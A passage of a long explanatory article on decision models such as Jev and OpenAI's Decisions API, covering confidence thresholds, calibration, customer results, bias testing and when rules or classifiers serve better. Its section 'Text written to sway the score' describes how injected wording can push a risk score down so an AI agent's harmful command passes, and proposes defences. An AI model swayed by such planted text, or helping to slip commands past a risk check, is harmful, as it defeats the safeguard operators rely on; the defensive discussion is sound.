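| none | 100% | 202 | 20.2% | $4,040 |

Sending all 1,000 tickets to people would cost $2,000. Using a threshold of 0.90, which follows from the costs alone, still costs less. But the 600 tickets that met that threshold contained 48 mistakes, twice the 24 predicted from the stated probabilities. The cheapest threshold in the table is 0.95.

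The decision to move a threshold should depend on the error rate of the cases just above it. The 0.90 row's 8% error rate is misleading for someone who tolerates 10%, because the average includes the 400 easy tickets with the highest scores. The 200 tickets between 0.90 and 0.95 have an error rate of 18%, so each costs $3.60 in expected mistakes and would cost $2 to review.

A developer with a fixed accuracy target can instead use the same curve to find the lowest threshold that meets it. Islam did this for the banking messages and found that, with a target of 95% correct, 58 to 60% of them could be handled without a person. In the invented data, 40% could be handled this way with the same target.

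Such a table is more reliable when each group contains more tickets. With 164 correct out of 200, the true share is probably between about 77% and 87%, which is below the 90% needed to break even. If the group had only 20 tickets and 16 were correct, the range would be roughly 60% to well over 90%, and the developer couldn't tell whether to automate them. Levin's demonstration uses 20 tickets in total, which he says is too few to choose a real threshold.

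A threshold may also fit the sample by chance. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) recommends five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the labeled cases into five parts, choosing the threshold on four, measuring its performance on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. The program can reuse the saved scores, so this requires no new API calls.

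Husain and Saha looked for errors in the conversation logs of an apartment-leasing agent, where a predicate flags possible failures and it is hard to put a price on a mistake. In such cases they look at precision, the share of flagged cases that contain a real failure, and recall, the share of real failures that the model flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and lower precision. A common compromise is to maximize the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), but this gives the two equal weight, which few businesses would choose if they considered it. Husain and Saha therefore set a minimum of 80% for each. If no threshold meets both minimums, they want that reported rather than the minimums relaxed.

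### Ranking well and failing at a cutoff

Husain and Saha also warn against leaving the threshold at 0.50 without checking it. In their example, a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every passing case 0.10. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups without error, but a threshold of 0.50 catches none of the failures.

Levin's tickets include a milder real case. Gemini Decision 1 scored most of the billing tickets above 0.75, but it gave 0.415 to a question about exceeding the plan's seat limit and 0.406 to a request for last year's statements. A cutoff at 0.50 would send both to the general queue. Both still scored higher than a question about moving the account to another company, which Levin had labeled "other" and which got 0.28.

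This can happen because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and that order can stay the same while individual scores cross a fixed threshold, as with temperature scaling. Lin (2026) found in *Beyond Ranking* that Jev was good at ordering search results, but only 66% of the pairs it scored above 0.9 in one collection were relevant.

The weakness matters for some uses and not for others. A shop whose staff can check 100 tickets a day can give them the 100 least certain ones, which requires only the ranking. A rule that issues a refund above 0.9 needs the score itself to be accurate. ICLR Blogposts illustrate the danger with a model that gives half of its answers a score of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right. It gives the other half 0.7 and gets 20% right. Someone who wants 80% accuracy and trusts the scores will accept every answer, because the scores average 0.8, but only 50% will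 be right. With labels, they would accept only the first half and get 80%.

The developer can remedy this either by keeping the scores and moving the cutoff, or by correcting the scores and then applying the cost rule. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes the same two approaches for classifiers in general. Tuning a cutoff to the cost of errors is an established idea, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, includes an example of it titled *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*.

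A common correction is Platt scaling, which adds a second adjustable number to the temperature scaling of the previous section. With z = ln(p / (1 − p)) as the raw score, the corrected probability is

p_new = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

The developer fits a and b to the labeled cases. The factor a spreads the scores out or pulls them together, as temperature does, and b shifts them all up or down. Husain and Saha's imaginary model needs the shift because temperature scaling alone can never move a score from below 0.5 to above it. With a = 3 and b = 3.9, its score of 0.40 becomes about 0.94 and its score of 0.10 becomes about 0.06. Molas (2026) estimates in *Jev can't be calibrated* that a few hundred labeled examples can be enough for the fit.

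Moving the cutoff is simpler, and it works just as well for a single decision with fixed costs. Corrected probabilities are more useful when the cost of a mistake varies. If a review costs $2, the threshold is 0.90 for a mistake that costs $20 and 0.99 for one that costs $200. With corrected probabilities, a program can calculate the threshold for each order from the order's value. Without them, the developer has to find a separate cutoff for each price range and needs enough labeled cases in each.

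### When to check the threshold again

A threshold belongs to one combination of model, question and inputs, and a change to any of them can make it wrong.

LoopDesk lists a model swap among its reasons to retune. A hosted model may also change while keeping the same name. When OpenAI fixed the bug in Luna's image understanding in September, it still called the model GPT-6 Luna. A similar fix today could change every score the lamp shop's warehouse gets for its photos.

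Wording matters because it is the only information the model has. Levin's instructions defined billing as "charges, invoices, payments or refunds". The question about seats mentions none of these, which may be why it scored only 0.415. Adding "plan limits" to the definition would probably raise that score and might well raise others. Adding an option to a choice question can also change the existing scores, because the new option takes its share of the probability from the others.

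Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Molas points out that two companies can define spam in exactly the same way but receive different mixtures of mail. The model gives the same message the same probability at both companies, so it may be calibrated for one and not the other. Suppose the model assigns about 0.9 to 18% of messages that report a double charge and to 2% of all other messages. During a week with a payment fault, 500 of the lamp shop's 1,000 messages report double charges. The model assigns about 0.9 to 90 of those and 10 of the others, so 90% of the group is correct, which matches the score. After the shop fixes the fault, only 50 messages in 1,000 report double charges. The same model, asked the same question, now assigns about 0.9 to 9 real reports and 19 other messages, so only about a third of the group is correct.

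Detecting such a change requires labels for the cases that the program handles automatically. The review queue can't supply them because it contains only cases that fell below the threshold, but a team can get them by also sending a random sample of the automatic cases to a person. If the program handles 400 tickets a day automatically and people check 5% of them, that adds 20 reviews, or $40, a day and produces about 600 new labels a month. Software can keep these records. Bernstein, for example, logs each probability from a router or judge with the eventual outcome and uses the log to compute the Brier score, the expected calibration error and the data for a reliability diagram.

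## The case for moving language-model calls to the API

Choosing and maintaining a threshold takes work, so developers need a good reason to move calls that already run on a language model. Advocates of decision models say that many of these calls, though not all, never needed generated text. In *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* (Kerner, 2026), Pavan Pothukuchi, who heads the AI platform at the data company Snowflake, says that summaries, free-form extraction and real multistep reasoning still need a general-purpose model.

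### Calls that only pick from a list

An AI agent makes many small choices during a long task. In an 18 September post, *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, the web-hosting company Vercel lists some that a developer could hand to Jev: which tool the agent should use next, whether it should continue, retry, ask the user or stop, how risky an action is, and whether another model's output is acceptable. The developer has already written code for each outcome. If the program can only continue, retry, ask or stop, it uses even a long and thoughtful reply only to choose one of those four branches, and discards the rest of the text.

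Michael Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, similarly told Kerner that a chat model produces a paragraph that has to be parsed, whereas a label with a probability "drops straight into a column you can filter, join, and report on".

For calls like these, generated text has several drawbacks and little use. It takes time to produce, OpenAI charges for it, the program may fail to read it, and it gives no dependable sign of doubt. The problems also accumulate over a task. If one reply in 200 is unreadable and a task needs 20 replies, the chance of at least one failure is

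1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

so nearly one task in ten needs a retry. Strict structured output prevents most of these failures, and a developer who already uses it gains less from switching. But it doesn't help with the waiting time, which adds up whenever each choice depends on the one before.

### Why a less accurate model may be enough

A small model that answers in one pass will probably make more mistakes than a large one that reasons first. The advocates' best reply is that the program can discard some of the small model's answers.

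Suppose a language model gets 95% of cases right and a decision model only 90%. The program keeps the 80% of decisions with the highest confidence, of which 97% are right. It escalates the other 20%, which are harder, and the language model gets 85% of those right. The accuracy of the whole system is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.946

The decision model alone makes twice as many mistakes as the language model, but combining the two loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy and needs only a fifth of the language-model calls. Most of the argument for the cheaper model therefore depends on its confidence scores separating easy cases from hard ones. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the program would keep 80% of the answers at 90% accuracy and send an ordinary mix of cases to the language model, for an overall accuracy of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.91.

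Southbridge AI, a startup, built a system of this kind to identify which entries in Ohio's campaign finance records refer to the same donor or committee. Jev did most of the matching, and a second model reviewed the uncertain cases. According to Kerner, Southbridge reported that this cut its model costs by 99.56% compared with using a frontier model, one of the most capable models on the market. That would reduce a $100 bill to 44 cents. Southbridge must have sent very few cases for review or used a cheap second model, since sending even 1% of all cases to the frontier model would cost about a dollar.

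Cheap decisions also let developers add checks they would otherwise leave out. One of Ganglani's patterns for controlling costs is a gate, a small question that determines whether to make an expensive call. *Jev很快，但我们使用AI从来不只为了「快」* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, takes this further. Its author, who writes as 陌晨, expects the excitement about Jev itself to be short-lived, but argues that once a judgement costs almost nothing, developers will ask for one before routing a request, after a search, after generating a text and again before acting on it. The essay compares this to coal use in the 19th century, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines didn't reduce consumption, because people found more uses for them.

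This is a good argument for decision models, though it isn't quite an argument for replacement. Many of the new checks would replace nothing.

### What OpenAI's customers report

Five customers describe their results in OpenAI's announcement of 22 October, which Newsroom America summarizes. A dash in the table means the customer doesn't give that information.

| Customer | Task | Compared with | Speed | Cost | Accuracy |
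| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | Linking AI spending to the work it paid for | GPT-6 Luna | 4 times faster | 30% lower | No loss |
| Sierra | – | "Our previous approach" | About 3 times faster | 90% lower per call | No drop in customer outcomes |
| Datadog | Rating the risk of agents' commands | "Available frontier models" | 40 times faster at p95 | – | Comparable |
| Box | Choosing the next step for documents | Responses API | About 5 times faster | – | The same on 30 cases |
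| Speak | Choosing the next action in a language lesson | – | 0.13 s, down from 1.4 s | – | – |

#### Ramp and Sierra

The comparison by Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, is the most informative because it uses the same model on both sides. René Sultan, a research engineer there, compared the API with GPT-6 Luna, the model that powers it, so the fourfold gain in speed can't come from switching to a smaller model.

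Ramp's 30% saving is much smaller than Southbridge's. The API removes only Luna's charge for output, so if Ramp's prompts stayed the same length, it saved what it used to spend on output. A company that moves from a much more expensive model can save far more, but it could have gotten part of that saving by making ordinary calls to Luna.

Sierra makes AI agents for customer service. Its engineer Ajeet Grewal is the only one of the five who explicitly mentions a previous approach, though he doesn't say what it was. He says 95% of requests to the API finish in under 280 milliseconds (its p95 latency). If the "about 3×" speedup refers to the same measure, the old approach took roughly 0.8 seconds. That would be quick for a model that reasons at length, so Sierra was probably already using something fairly fast.

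Grewal also reports no drop in customer outcomes. For a business, outcomes are a better test than the share of correct labels because they include the consequences of mistakes. A wrong label that sends a customer away does much more harm than one the agent corrects in its next sentence. But Grewal gives no figures for the outcomes, and they depend on so many other things that a small drop could easily go unnoticed.

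#### Datadog

Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems. Its agents propose commands to repair faults, and the Decisions API rates the risk of each command before it runs. AJ Stuyvenberg, a staff engineer, says the API is fast enough to put this check in the "hot path", the steps that must finish before the repair can happen.

He doesn't say that Datadog previously used a frontier model for this job. If such models were too slow for the hot path, the API may have let Datadog add a check it didn't have before, much as the Huxiu essay predicts.

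The fortyfold figure also compares the slow end of each model's range. A reasoning model's response time usually varies between requests, so its p95 can be several times its typical response time, and the typical difference between the models may be smaller than 40 to 1. The slow end is still the right comparison for an automatic repair, because a check that occasionally takes half a minute delays the repair at a bad moment.

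"Comparable accuracy" is harder to interpret here than in the other cases. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a model that rates every command as safe is 99% accurate but useless as a safeguard. Anyone considering the API for a similar purpose would want to know what share of the dangerous commands it identified and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

#### Box

Box stores and manages documents for companies. It combines the API with Box Extract, its data-extraction product, to classify business documents and send them to the right next step. Biswaroop Palit, a vice president at Box, bases his comparison on 30 certificates of insurance, which prove that a business is insured.

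Palit says the accuracy matched that of the Responses API but not how high it was. Suppose both got all 30 cases right. A system with a true error rate of e has a probability of (1 − e)^30 of doing that, and this probability falls to 5% when

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A system with a perfect score could therefore still have an error rate of almost 10%. A system that gets one document in 20 wrong would make no mistakes on the test about one time in five. If both systems got 27 right, the true accuracy of each could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, so one could be clearly better than the other without the test revealing it.

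Thirty cases are more convincing evidence about speed, because a fivefold difference is noticeable even in a small sample. But the fivefold figure covers only the choice of route. If extracting the data from a certificate takes ten seconds and choosing the route used to take one, the whole process goes from 11 seconds to 10.2.

Box sends its lower-confidence cases to reviewers, as OpenAI recommends. Palit doesn't say what share of cases that is, but the company saves much less if reviewers handle half the certificates than if they handle one in 20.

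#### Speak

Speak makes an app for practising foreign languages in conversation. Andrew Hsu, the company's chief technology officer, tested the API inside GPT-Live and found that the app took its next action after 0.13 seconds, down from 1.4. Learners will notice the difference, since 1.4 seconds is a long pause in a conversation. Some of the gain may come from querying the API while the learner is still talking. Hsu doesn't mention accuracy, so the app may also be misjudging unfinished sentences more often.

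OpenAI chose all five statements to advertise the product, so they are unlikely to include one from a company that tried the API and gave up on it. The statements are reasonable evidence that the API works well for some tasks, but they don't show how often a switch succeeds. None of the five customers reports whether the confidence scores matched the share of correct answers, although Box relies on the scores to decide which documents people see.

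### Results with other decision models

MotherDuck, which sells a cloud service based on the database DuckDB, has published a larger test of Jev. Kerner reports that the test used 100,000 news articles from a public data set with four topics. Jev labelled them in 40 seconds for 50 cents and got 89% right. An OpenAI model, which Kerner doesn't name, took nearly 32 minutes, cost $37.58 and got 88% right.

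With so many articles, luck can't explain much of the result, so the cheaper model was probably at least as accurate on this task. However, four broad news topics are much easier to tell apart than, say, 40 kinds of insurance claim. MotherDuck also offers Jev to its paying customers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Stephanie Walter of HyperFRAME Research told Kerner that the comparison should include traditional machine learning and rules, "not just expensive general-purpose LLMs".

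Astronomer, which sells a managed version of the workflow software Apache Airflow, sorts about 250,000 job titles by the kind of person and the function they describe. It tested Jev on 4,000 of them. The test took 66 seconds and cost 16 cents, compared with an estimated $11 to $21 at list price for AI_CLASSIFY, the Snowflake function that Astronomer uses for the job. Kerner gives no accuracy figure for the test. When his article appeared, Astronomer was considering a switch but still running the production job on AI_CLASSIFY.

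A decision model can also save time by making a slower step unnecessary. Microsoft's *Hypercharging Work IQ with Decision APIs* (2026) describes a test with Work IQ, a Microsoft service that gives AI agents access to workplace information. Work IQ has three tools, called fetch, retrieve and ask. The test compared letting a decision model pick the tool for each question with always using ask. When the decision model picked the tool, the median time fell from 22.3 to 5.6 seconds, and the answer arrived sooner on 12 of 13 questions.

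Thirteen questions are enough to show that routing was usually faster. If each method were equally likely to finish first, routing would be faster on 12 or more of the 13 less than once in 500 attempts. But 13 questions are too few to show whether the decision model reliably picks the right tool, and a faster answer is no improvement if it comes from the wrong one. The author names Microsoft-Decision-1, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API as three services that could choose the tool.

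This kind of saving is possible even when the decision doesn't replace an earlier call. The program makes one more call than before but still finishes sooner, because the extra call often lets it skip the slow tool.

### Support in developer tools

Moving a call is easier when the tools a developer already uses support decision models. OpenAI's API works inside GPT-Live, and Willison's plugin lets a developer send it a question and an image from the command line without writing a program. Most of the other integrations so far are for Jev, which had a three-week head start.

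Web-hosting companies were the quickest to adopt Jev. According to Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026), Vercel added it to its toolkit for AI apps on 16 September, through an experimental function called `evaluate()`, and Netlify followed a day later. Netlify's customers can use it without a separate account or key, and they pay with their existing credits. Vercel has since let coding agents make "typed decisions" through its MCP server, which connects agents to outside tools using a common standard.

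The data platforms have an obvious use for decision models, since a company may want the same judgement on every row of a table with millions of rows. Kerner describes several approaches:

- Databricks is testing a function called `ai_decide` that, according to the company, is compatible with Jev's API. It also shows customers how to run SemIf-OpenJev, a community project that reads the probabilities of the options from an existing open-weight model.
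- Snowflake has built its own decision model and is trying it out with selected customers. The model runs inside Snowflake's security perimeter, so the data stays under the rules that already govern it.
- Extensions for DuckDB and PostgreSQL let a database query call Jev directly.

Astronomer is adding an Airflow feature that sends a workflow down different paths depending on Jev's answer and holds back rows below a minimum confidence for a person to check. Another feature uses the model to identify why a job failed. If the cause is a missing permission, the job stops at once, because retrying won't help. If it is a network fault, the job waits briefly and retries. Programmers have usually handled this with lists of error codes, which fail when an error message takes a form nobody anticipated.

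These integrations strengthen the case for decision models more than the case for OpenAI's in particular. A team that keeps its data in Snowflake may prefer a model that runs there, even if OpenAI's is just as good.

### How widely developers use decision models

The best public figures on adoption come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway forwards developers' requests to models from many companies. Vercel reports that nearly 13% of the gateway's paying teams used Jev within 24 hours of it becoming available there. That was about twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and more than six times the share for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. No other recent launch had reached 7% in that time.

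This is strong evidence of interest, but Vercel counted teams, so a team that sent a single test question counts as much as one that sent a million. Trying Jev cost next to nothing, and there was no similar product to compare it with, whereas a new language model joins dozens that do roughly the same job. Vercel writes that the next test is whether the early adoption lasts. The figures also predate OpenAI's API by almost three weeks.

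We have little evidence about OpenAI's own service beyond the customer statements. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread announcing the public beta had 19,679 views and 27 replies by mid-October. The thread for GPT-6 Sol and Luna had 20,965 views and the one for GPT-Live had 3,851. Developers were evidently curious about the API, but page views don't measure how many of them built working applications with it.

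Better usage data would still need careful reading, because decision models' share of use depends on whether it is measured in requests or spending. Suppose a gateway handles 1,000 requests, and 250 of them go to a decision model with 1,000 input tokens each. At OpenAI's price, those 250 cost 2.5 cents in total. If the other 750 generate text at one cent each, they cost $7.50. Decision models then account for a quarter of the requests but about 0.3% of the spending. Counting requests can also understate their use, since a single request to OpenAI's API may contain 400 questions.

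Decision models can also handle a large share of requests without replacing many language-model calls. For example, an application might make 100 language-model calls an hour. If its developer moves 20 of them to a decision model and adds 180 new checks because decisions are so cheap, decision models will handle 200 of the 280 calls, or 71%, but will have replaced only 20 of the original 100. To measure replacement, a gateway would have to track the same applications over time and count their language-model calls before and after they start using a decision model.

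## The case for keeping language models, trained classifiers or fixed rules

People may want to read a language model's reply even when a program only has to pick one of four branches and discards most of the text. For instance, a support manager may ask why a ticket went to the wrong team, and a decision model doesn't give the manager any text to read.

### A number without reasons

Willison is uneasy about Jev, which he calls a further step towards black-box systems whose workings nobody can inspect. If Jev marks an email as spam, the reply doesn't show which part of the email led to that decision.

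In *To Make, or to Buy*, Parikh (2026) gives Jev a restaurant review, "Some damn good curly fries - seasoning was something", and asks how enthusiastic the reviewer was. Jev assigns 0.51 to "Happy" and 0.49 to "Thrilled". The odd remark about the seasoning could explain the near-even split, but a reader can't tell from the scores whether it does.

Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, asked several models whether it was going to rain today. The language model identified the information it needed, while Jev returned only a value. Rao writes that this value can only be true or false, but TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation gives it as a number from 0 to 1, so Jev can indicate uncertainty. Even so, a probability of 0.5 could mean that the forecast is evenly balanced or that the model lacks both a forecast and the name of the city. A language model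 can respond with a question about the city. Rao argues that a developer using a decision model has to work out beforehand what information is relevant and include all of it in the request.

A "not enough information" option recovers some of this. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, offered it to Microsoft's model, Perplexity's and two versions of Cloudflare's Clef. All four picked it in all 12 cases where information was missing. But when the information was there and the right answer wasn't among the options, Microsoft's model and Clef Flash recognized this in all 12 cases, Perplexity's in nine and the ordinary Clef in four. Even a correct "not enough information" doesn't identify the missing fact, so the developer needs a separate predicate for each fact that matters, such as "Does the message name an order?"

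The best reply to the black-box objection is that a language model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, as Willison concedes. The model generates the explanation one likely token at a time, like any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation behind the label. A model may cite lack of experience when it rejects an applicant, then accept the same application with only the name changed.

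But even an explanation that isn't the real cause can be useful, because a person can check the claims in it. If the model writes that the customer paid twice on 3 October and the shop's records show one payment, the reviewer knows to ignore the label. A score of 0.97 alone gives the reviewer nothing to check. This matters when somebody reviews or contests the decision, and much less for a misrouted ticket that a colleague can forward in ten seconds.

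### Bias, and how to test for it

Willison hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants, because its scores could conceal bias in the model. When he had Jev score every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", wealthy Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto, which is much poorer and mostly Latino, scored lowest.

The test doesn't show what drove the ranking. In the Bay Area, income, schools, crime and ethnicity are correlated with one another and with what people have written about these places. The question also gave no criteria for a good city, so the model had to supply its own. It would have to do the same if an employer asked "Good candidate?", and the consequences would be worse.

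A better test changes one attribute and holds everything else constant. An employer could take 500 past applications, make two copies of each and change only the name at the top. The program asks the same question about both copies, such as "Does this applicant meet the listed requirements?", and subtracts one probability from the other:

d = p(with name A) − p(with name B)

With s as the standard deviation of the 500 differences, the 95% range for the average difference is

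average d ± 1.96 × s / √500

If the average is 0.02 and s is 0.10, the range is about 0.011 to 0.029. It excludes zero, so the name probably affects the score.

Even a gap of 0.02 can change who passes, so the employer should also count the decisions it changes. Suppose the program invites applicants who score above 0.70, and that only the copy with name A passes in 30 pairs, while only the copy with name B passes in ten. If the name made no difference to who passes, a split at least this lopsided in favor of A would occur in about one in 900 such tests.

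The tester should use several names for each group, since a name can also suggest age or social class, and include a control that swaps two names from the same group. If that swap changes the scores as much as a swap between groups does, the model is reacting to names in general.

At 800 tokens per application, the 1,000 copies come to 800,000 tokens. At the prices Willison lists, that costs 8 cents with OpenAI and about 3 cents with Jev. Anyone can afford bias tests on this scale, and the advocates are right to count that in favor of decision models.

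The same approach partly answers Willison's question about spam. The program deletes one sentence of the email at a time and resubmits the email each time. If removing a link lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.31, the link mattered. But the method can miss overlapping causes. If either of two sentences is enough to make the email look like spam, deleting only one changes the probability little.

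Tests like these find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. Swapping names won't reveal whether the model gives lower scores to applicants with a two-year gap in employment, which would put many parents at a disadvantage. Willison's warning therefore still applies, because a clean result doesn't justify letting a score rank applicants.

### Questions that take several steps

Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to Jev's documentation, the model cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. TypeSafe sets a broader limit in its introduction, recommending "gut-check" questions, which a knowledgeable person could answer within a few seconds, and advising developers to split up anything that requires extended reasoning. The two descriptions are consistent, since few people could add up 40 invoices in a few seconds.

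The limit plausibly exists because a model that answers in one pass, unlike a reasoning model, cannot write out an intermediate result, such as a subtotal, and refer back to it before the next step.

OpenAI's requirement of "bounded answers" limits the form of the answer, not the difficulty of the question. "Do these 40 invoices add up to more than 10,000 euros?" has a bounded answer, but finding it requires adding 40 amounts. GPT-6 Luna may be able to solve such a problem through the Responses API, where it can reason first, but that doesn't mean it can do so through the Decisions API.

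Ordinary code can handle most of these cases. Fatih Kadir Akın's jev-leftpad, one of the joke programs that Willison collected, uses Jev to choose how many spaces, from 0 to 10, to put in front of a text to reach a given length. A single subtraction does this without error. If a customer bought a lamp on 28 September and asks to return it on 30 October, code can also calculate that 32 days have passed and that the shop's 30-day return period is over. The model then only has to judge what depends on language, such as whether the customer is describing a fault or a change of mind.

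In *Jev for 10-K Data Extraction*, Soleimanian recommends a similar division for the annual reports that American companies file with the stock market regulator. Pattern-matching code or a generative model first extracts candidate values, then Jev picks the right one. TypeSafe's own example is a startup pitch. The developer asks separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, rather than asking for one overall rating, and combines the scores with a formula. If priorities change, the developer adjusts a weight without changing the questions.

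This works only if somebody can list the parts in advance. In *Jev this, Jev that*, Sarajčić (2026) used Jev to judge whether a code change completed a task, and it too often judged finished work incomplete. He wouldn't use it as a cheaper reviewer. Whether a change is complete depends on how its parts work together, and the relevant parts differ from task to task. He found Jev more useful for identifying which requirements a coding agent claims in its notes to have met. Tests and a human reviewer still establish whether those claims are true.

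Developers can also escalate questions that need reasoning to a language model, but they shouldn't rely on low confidence to trigger the escalation, because the API may return a wrong answer with high confidence. If a type of question is known to need reasoning, the program should send it straight to a language model.

Long documents are another reason for caution. In version 1.14 of Jev, TypeSafe added longer inputs and images as experimental features, but in its release announcement the company declines to vouch for them in production. It cites "jaggedness", meaning that the model does well on some inputs and unexpectedly badly on others. TypeSafe's documentation also warns that the long-input setting is slower and less accurate, according to aDeM0Ri's *Jev: el modelo que no escribe, decide* (2026).

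### Models a team can run itself

Molas recalls that when Jev came out, many people on Twitter dismissed it as "just a fine-tuned BERT". BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018, and developers have long trained it further to sort texts into categories. This is a serious option for a company with 50,000 resolved tickets, which can train a model on its own customers' wording and mix of complaints, then run it on its own server.

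The company also decides when that model changes. A saved model gives the same scores next year as today, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a threshold goes out of date only when the tickets change. Scores from hosted models are less certain to stay the same. The sample request in Copes's guide specifies `jev-latest`, and the reply came from version 1.13.0. After TypeSafe released 1.14.0 on 14 October, a program with that setting could start getting different scores without any change to its code. Developers can avoid this by naming a version, since aDeM0Ri still listed both as available in late November, but TypeSafe decides how long the old one stays available. The samples for OpenAI's API by Willison and Ganglani specify `gpt-6-luna` without a version number.

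The other reason to run a model in-house is to keep data inside the company. Even if OpenAI processes a customer's text within one region, the text still leaves the company, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

A team without labels can still keep control by running an open-weight decision model. Kev's smallest version has 0.8 billion parameters, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop. The largest needs about 18 gigabytes, and so a good graphics card. Amazon has also released a free model, Strands Decider 2B, which Kerner links to in a list of new options. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's weights, so teams can't run Jev this way.

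The advocates reply that all this takes work. If labeling a ticket takes 30 seconds, 500 examples for each of four teams take about 17 hours. This adds less work than it seems to, because OpenAI also tells users of its API to set thresholds with labeled examples, and anyone who follows that advice already needs a few hundred. Upkeep is the bigger burden, because somebody has to keep the server running, notice when accuracy slips and retrain the model.

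Each new category adds to that work, because the team must label examples of it before retraining. A decision model avoids this step. Molas criticizes Jev's probabilities but still calls Jev a great alternative for people without data.

A team can also use the two approaches in sequence, starting with a decision model, saving the tickets along with staff corrections, and training a classifier once the categories have settled. The corrections are essential because a classifier trained on another model's raw answers would learn that model's mistakes. Smith similarly warns that decision models can inherit errors from the larger models their makers use to train or evaluate them.

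### Rules that already work

Some tasks don't need a model. As Kerner explains, fixed rules work when the answer can be read directly from the data, such as an amount above a limit or an ID that appears in two tables. Rules are also easy to correct. If the rule "messages containing 'charged twice' go to billing" misroutes a ticket, a manager can edit that line, and the change affects only messages with that phrase. Rewording a question for a decision model, by contrast, can change the score of every message.

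Ganglani recommends the Decisions API, but he found that "deterministic gates beat bigger models" when running an automated publishing system for his own website. Zinner's team kept its existing rules for ranking news stories after those rules found more of the important stories than Jev did.

Fixed rules handle free text poorly. A rule that looks for "charged twice" misses customers who write "double billed", "two payments" or "why is this on my card again". It also wrongly flags "I thought I'd been charged twice, but I was wrong". Each exception adds a line, and after a few hundred lines the rules may be as hard to understand as a model. Ganglani's cascade, which uses a model only for cases the rules can't settle, is a sensible compromise.

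### Text written to sway the score

People who write to a company often want a particular answer. A customer may know that certain phrases lead to a refund, and a spammer wants the email to look harmless. The model reads their text in the same request as the developer's question, so they can include wording meant to influence the result. No known method reliably stops a model from responding to such wording.

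A decision model writes no text, so nobody can trick it into writing an embarrassing reply or revealing a password. But if its score screens actions, as it does when Datadog rates its agents' commands, manipulating that score is enough to cause harm. An agent misled by text on a web page might propose a harmful command with a reassuring comment attached, and the comment could lower the risk score enough to let the command through.

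Confidence thresholds don't protect against this. Escalation catches cases where the model is unsure, whereas successful manipulation produces a confident wrong answer. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Switching back to a language model wouldn't solve the problem, because writers can also manipulate a language model through their choice of words. The same is true of trained classifiers, which spammers fooled long ago by misspelling suspicious words. Fixed rules are safer only if they check something the writer can't change, such as the shop's payment records when a customer makes a complaint.

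The best defense is therefore to limit what a score can authorize. The lamp shop can let a high score open a refund case, then have code confirm from the shop's records that it collected two payments. Datadog's customers could block the most destructive commands by rule and use the score only to stop additional commands, so a manipulated score could never allow a command that the rule prohibits. Developers can also adapt the paired test for bias by adding persuasive but irrelevant sentences to old cases and measuring how much the scores change. Limiting the number of attempts per user helps too.

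### Matching the method to the task

Few applications need to use only one method. Parikh compares the options to a computer's memory hierarchy, where the computer checks a small, fast memory first and a larger, slower one only if necessary. He formalizes the idea with Chow's reject rule, a classic result on when a classifier should decline to answer and pass the case on. Advocates and critics of decision models could probably both accept the methods in the table.

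| Feature of the task | Method | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data settles the answer | Fixed rule | Is the order still within the 30-day return period? |
| The answer depends on language, labels are few and mistakes are easy to undo | Decisions API with a tested threshold | Which team should get this message? |
| The categories are stable and thousands of labeled cases exist | The team's own classifier | Sorting tickets among the same four teams for years |
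| The data has to stay in-house and labels are few | Open-weight decision model on the team's own server | Sorting letters from patients |
| The task takes several steps that the developer can list | Code for the calculations, a decision model for the judgements | Is this a valid warranty claim? |
| The steps differ from case to case | Language model that reasons first, with human review if mistakes are costly | Does this code change complete the task? |
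| The user needs text | Language model | Explaining a refusal to a customer |
| The decision seriously affects a person, who may contest it | A person using written criteria | Choosing whom to interview for a job |
| The writer gains from a particular answer | Hard limits in code, with a score that can only add checks | Refunds, or commands from an AI agent |

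## How much time and money the switch saves

OpenAI advertises the Decisions API as "up to 10x faster" than GPT-6 Luna through the Responses API. Both sides of the comparison use Luna, so the claimed speedup comes from scoring the possible answers instead of generating one. The figure doesn't show how the API compares with a larger model, a trained classifier or Jev.

When the beta opened on 6 October, OpenAI promised in its changelog that typed answers would be "10x faster than the Responses API". It added "up to" only at general availability on 22 October. The service probably hadn't slowed down, since Newsroom America reports that OpenAI kept improving latency during the beta, partly by adding capacity in Asia. Ramp and Box made roughly the same comparison and found gains of four and five times, so four or five is a better guess than ten for ordinary work.

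The figure of about 150 milliseconds comes from DevDay. 杨, who reported it, said this was about ten times faster than Luna through the usual API, which puts an ordinary Luna call at around 1.5 seconds. 杨 doesn't give the input length, the number of questions in the request, or whether 150 milliseconds was typical or better than usual. The figure is believable, since Speak measured 0.13 seconds and Sierra gets 95% of its answers in under 280 milliseconds, but developers would be safer taking their own measurements before designing an application around it.

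### Where the waiting time goes

A decision model skips only the step of generating a reply. The request still has to travel to OpenAI's servers, and the model still has to read the input.

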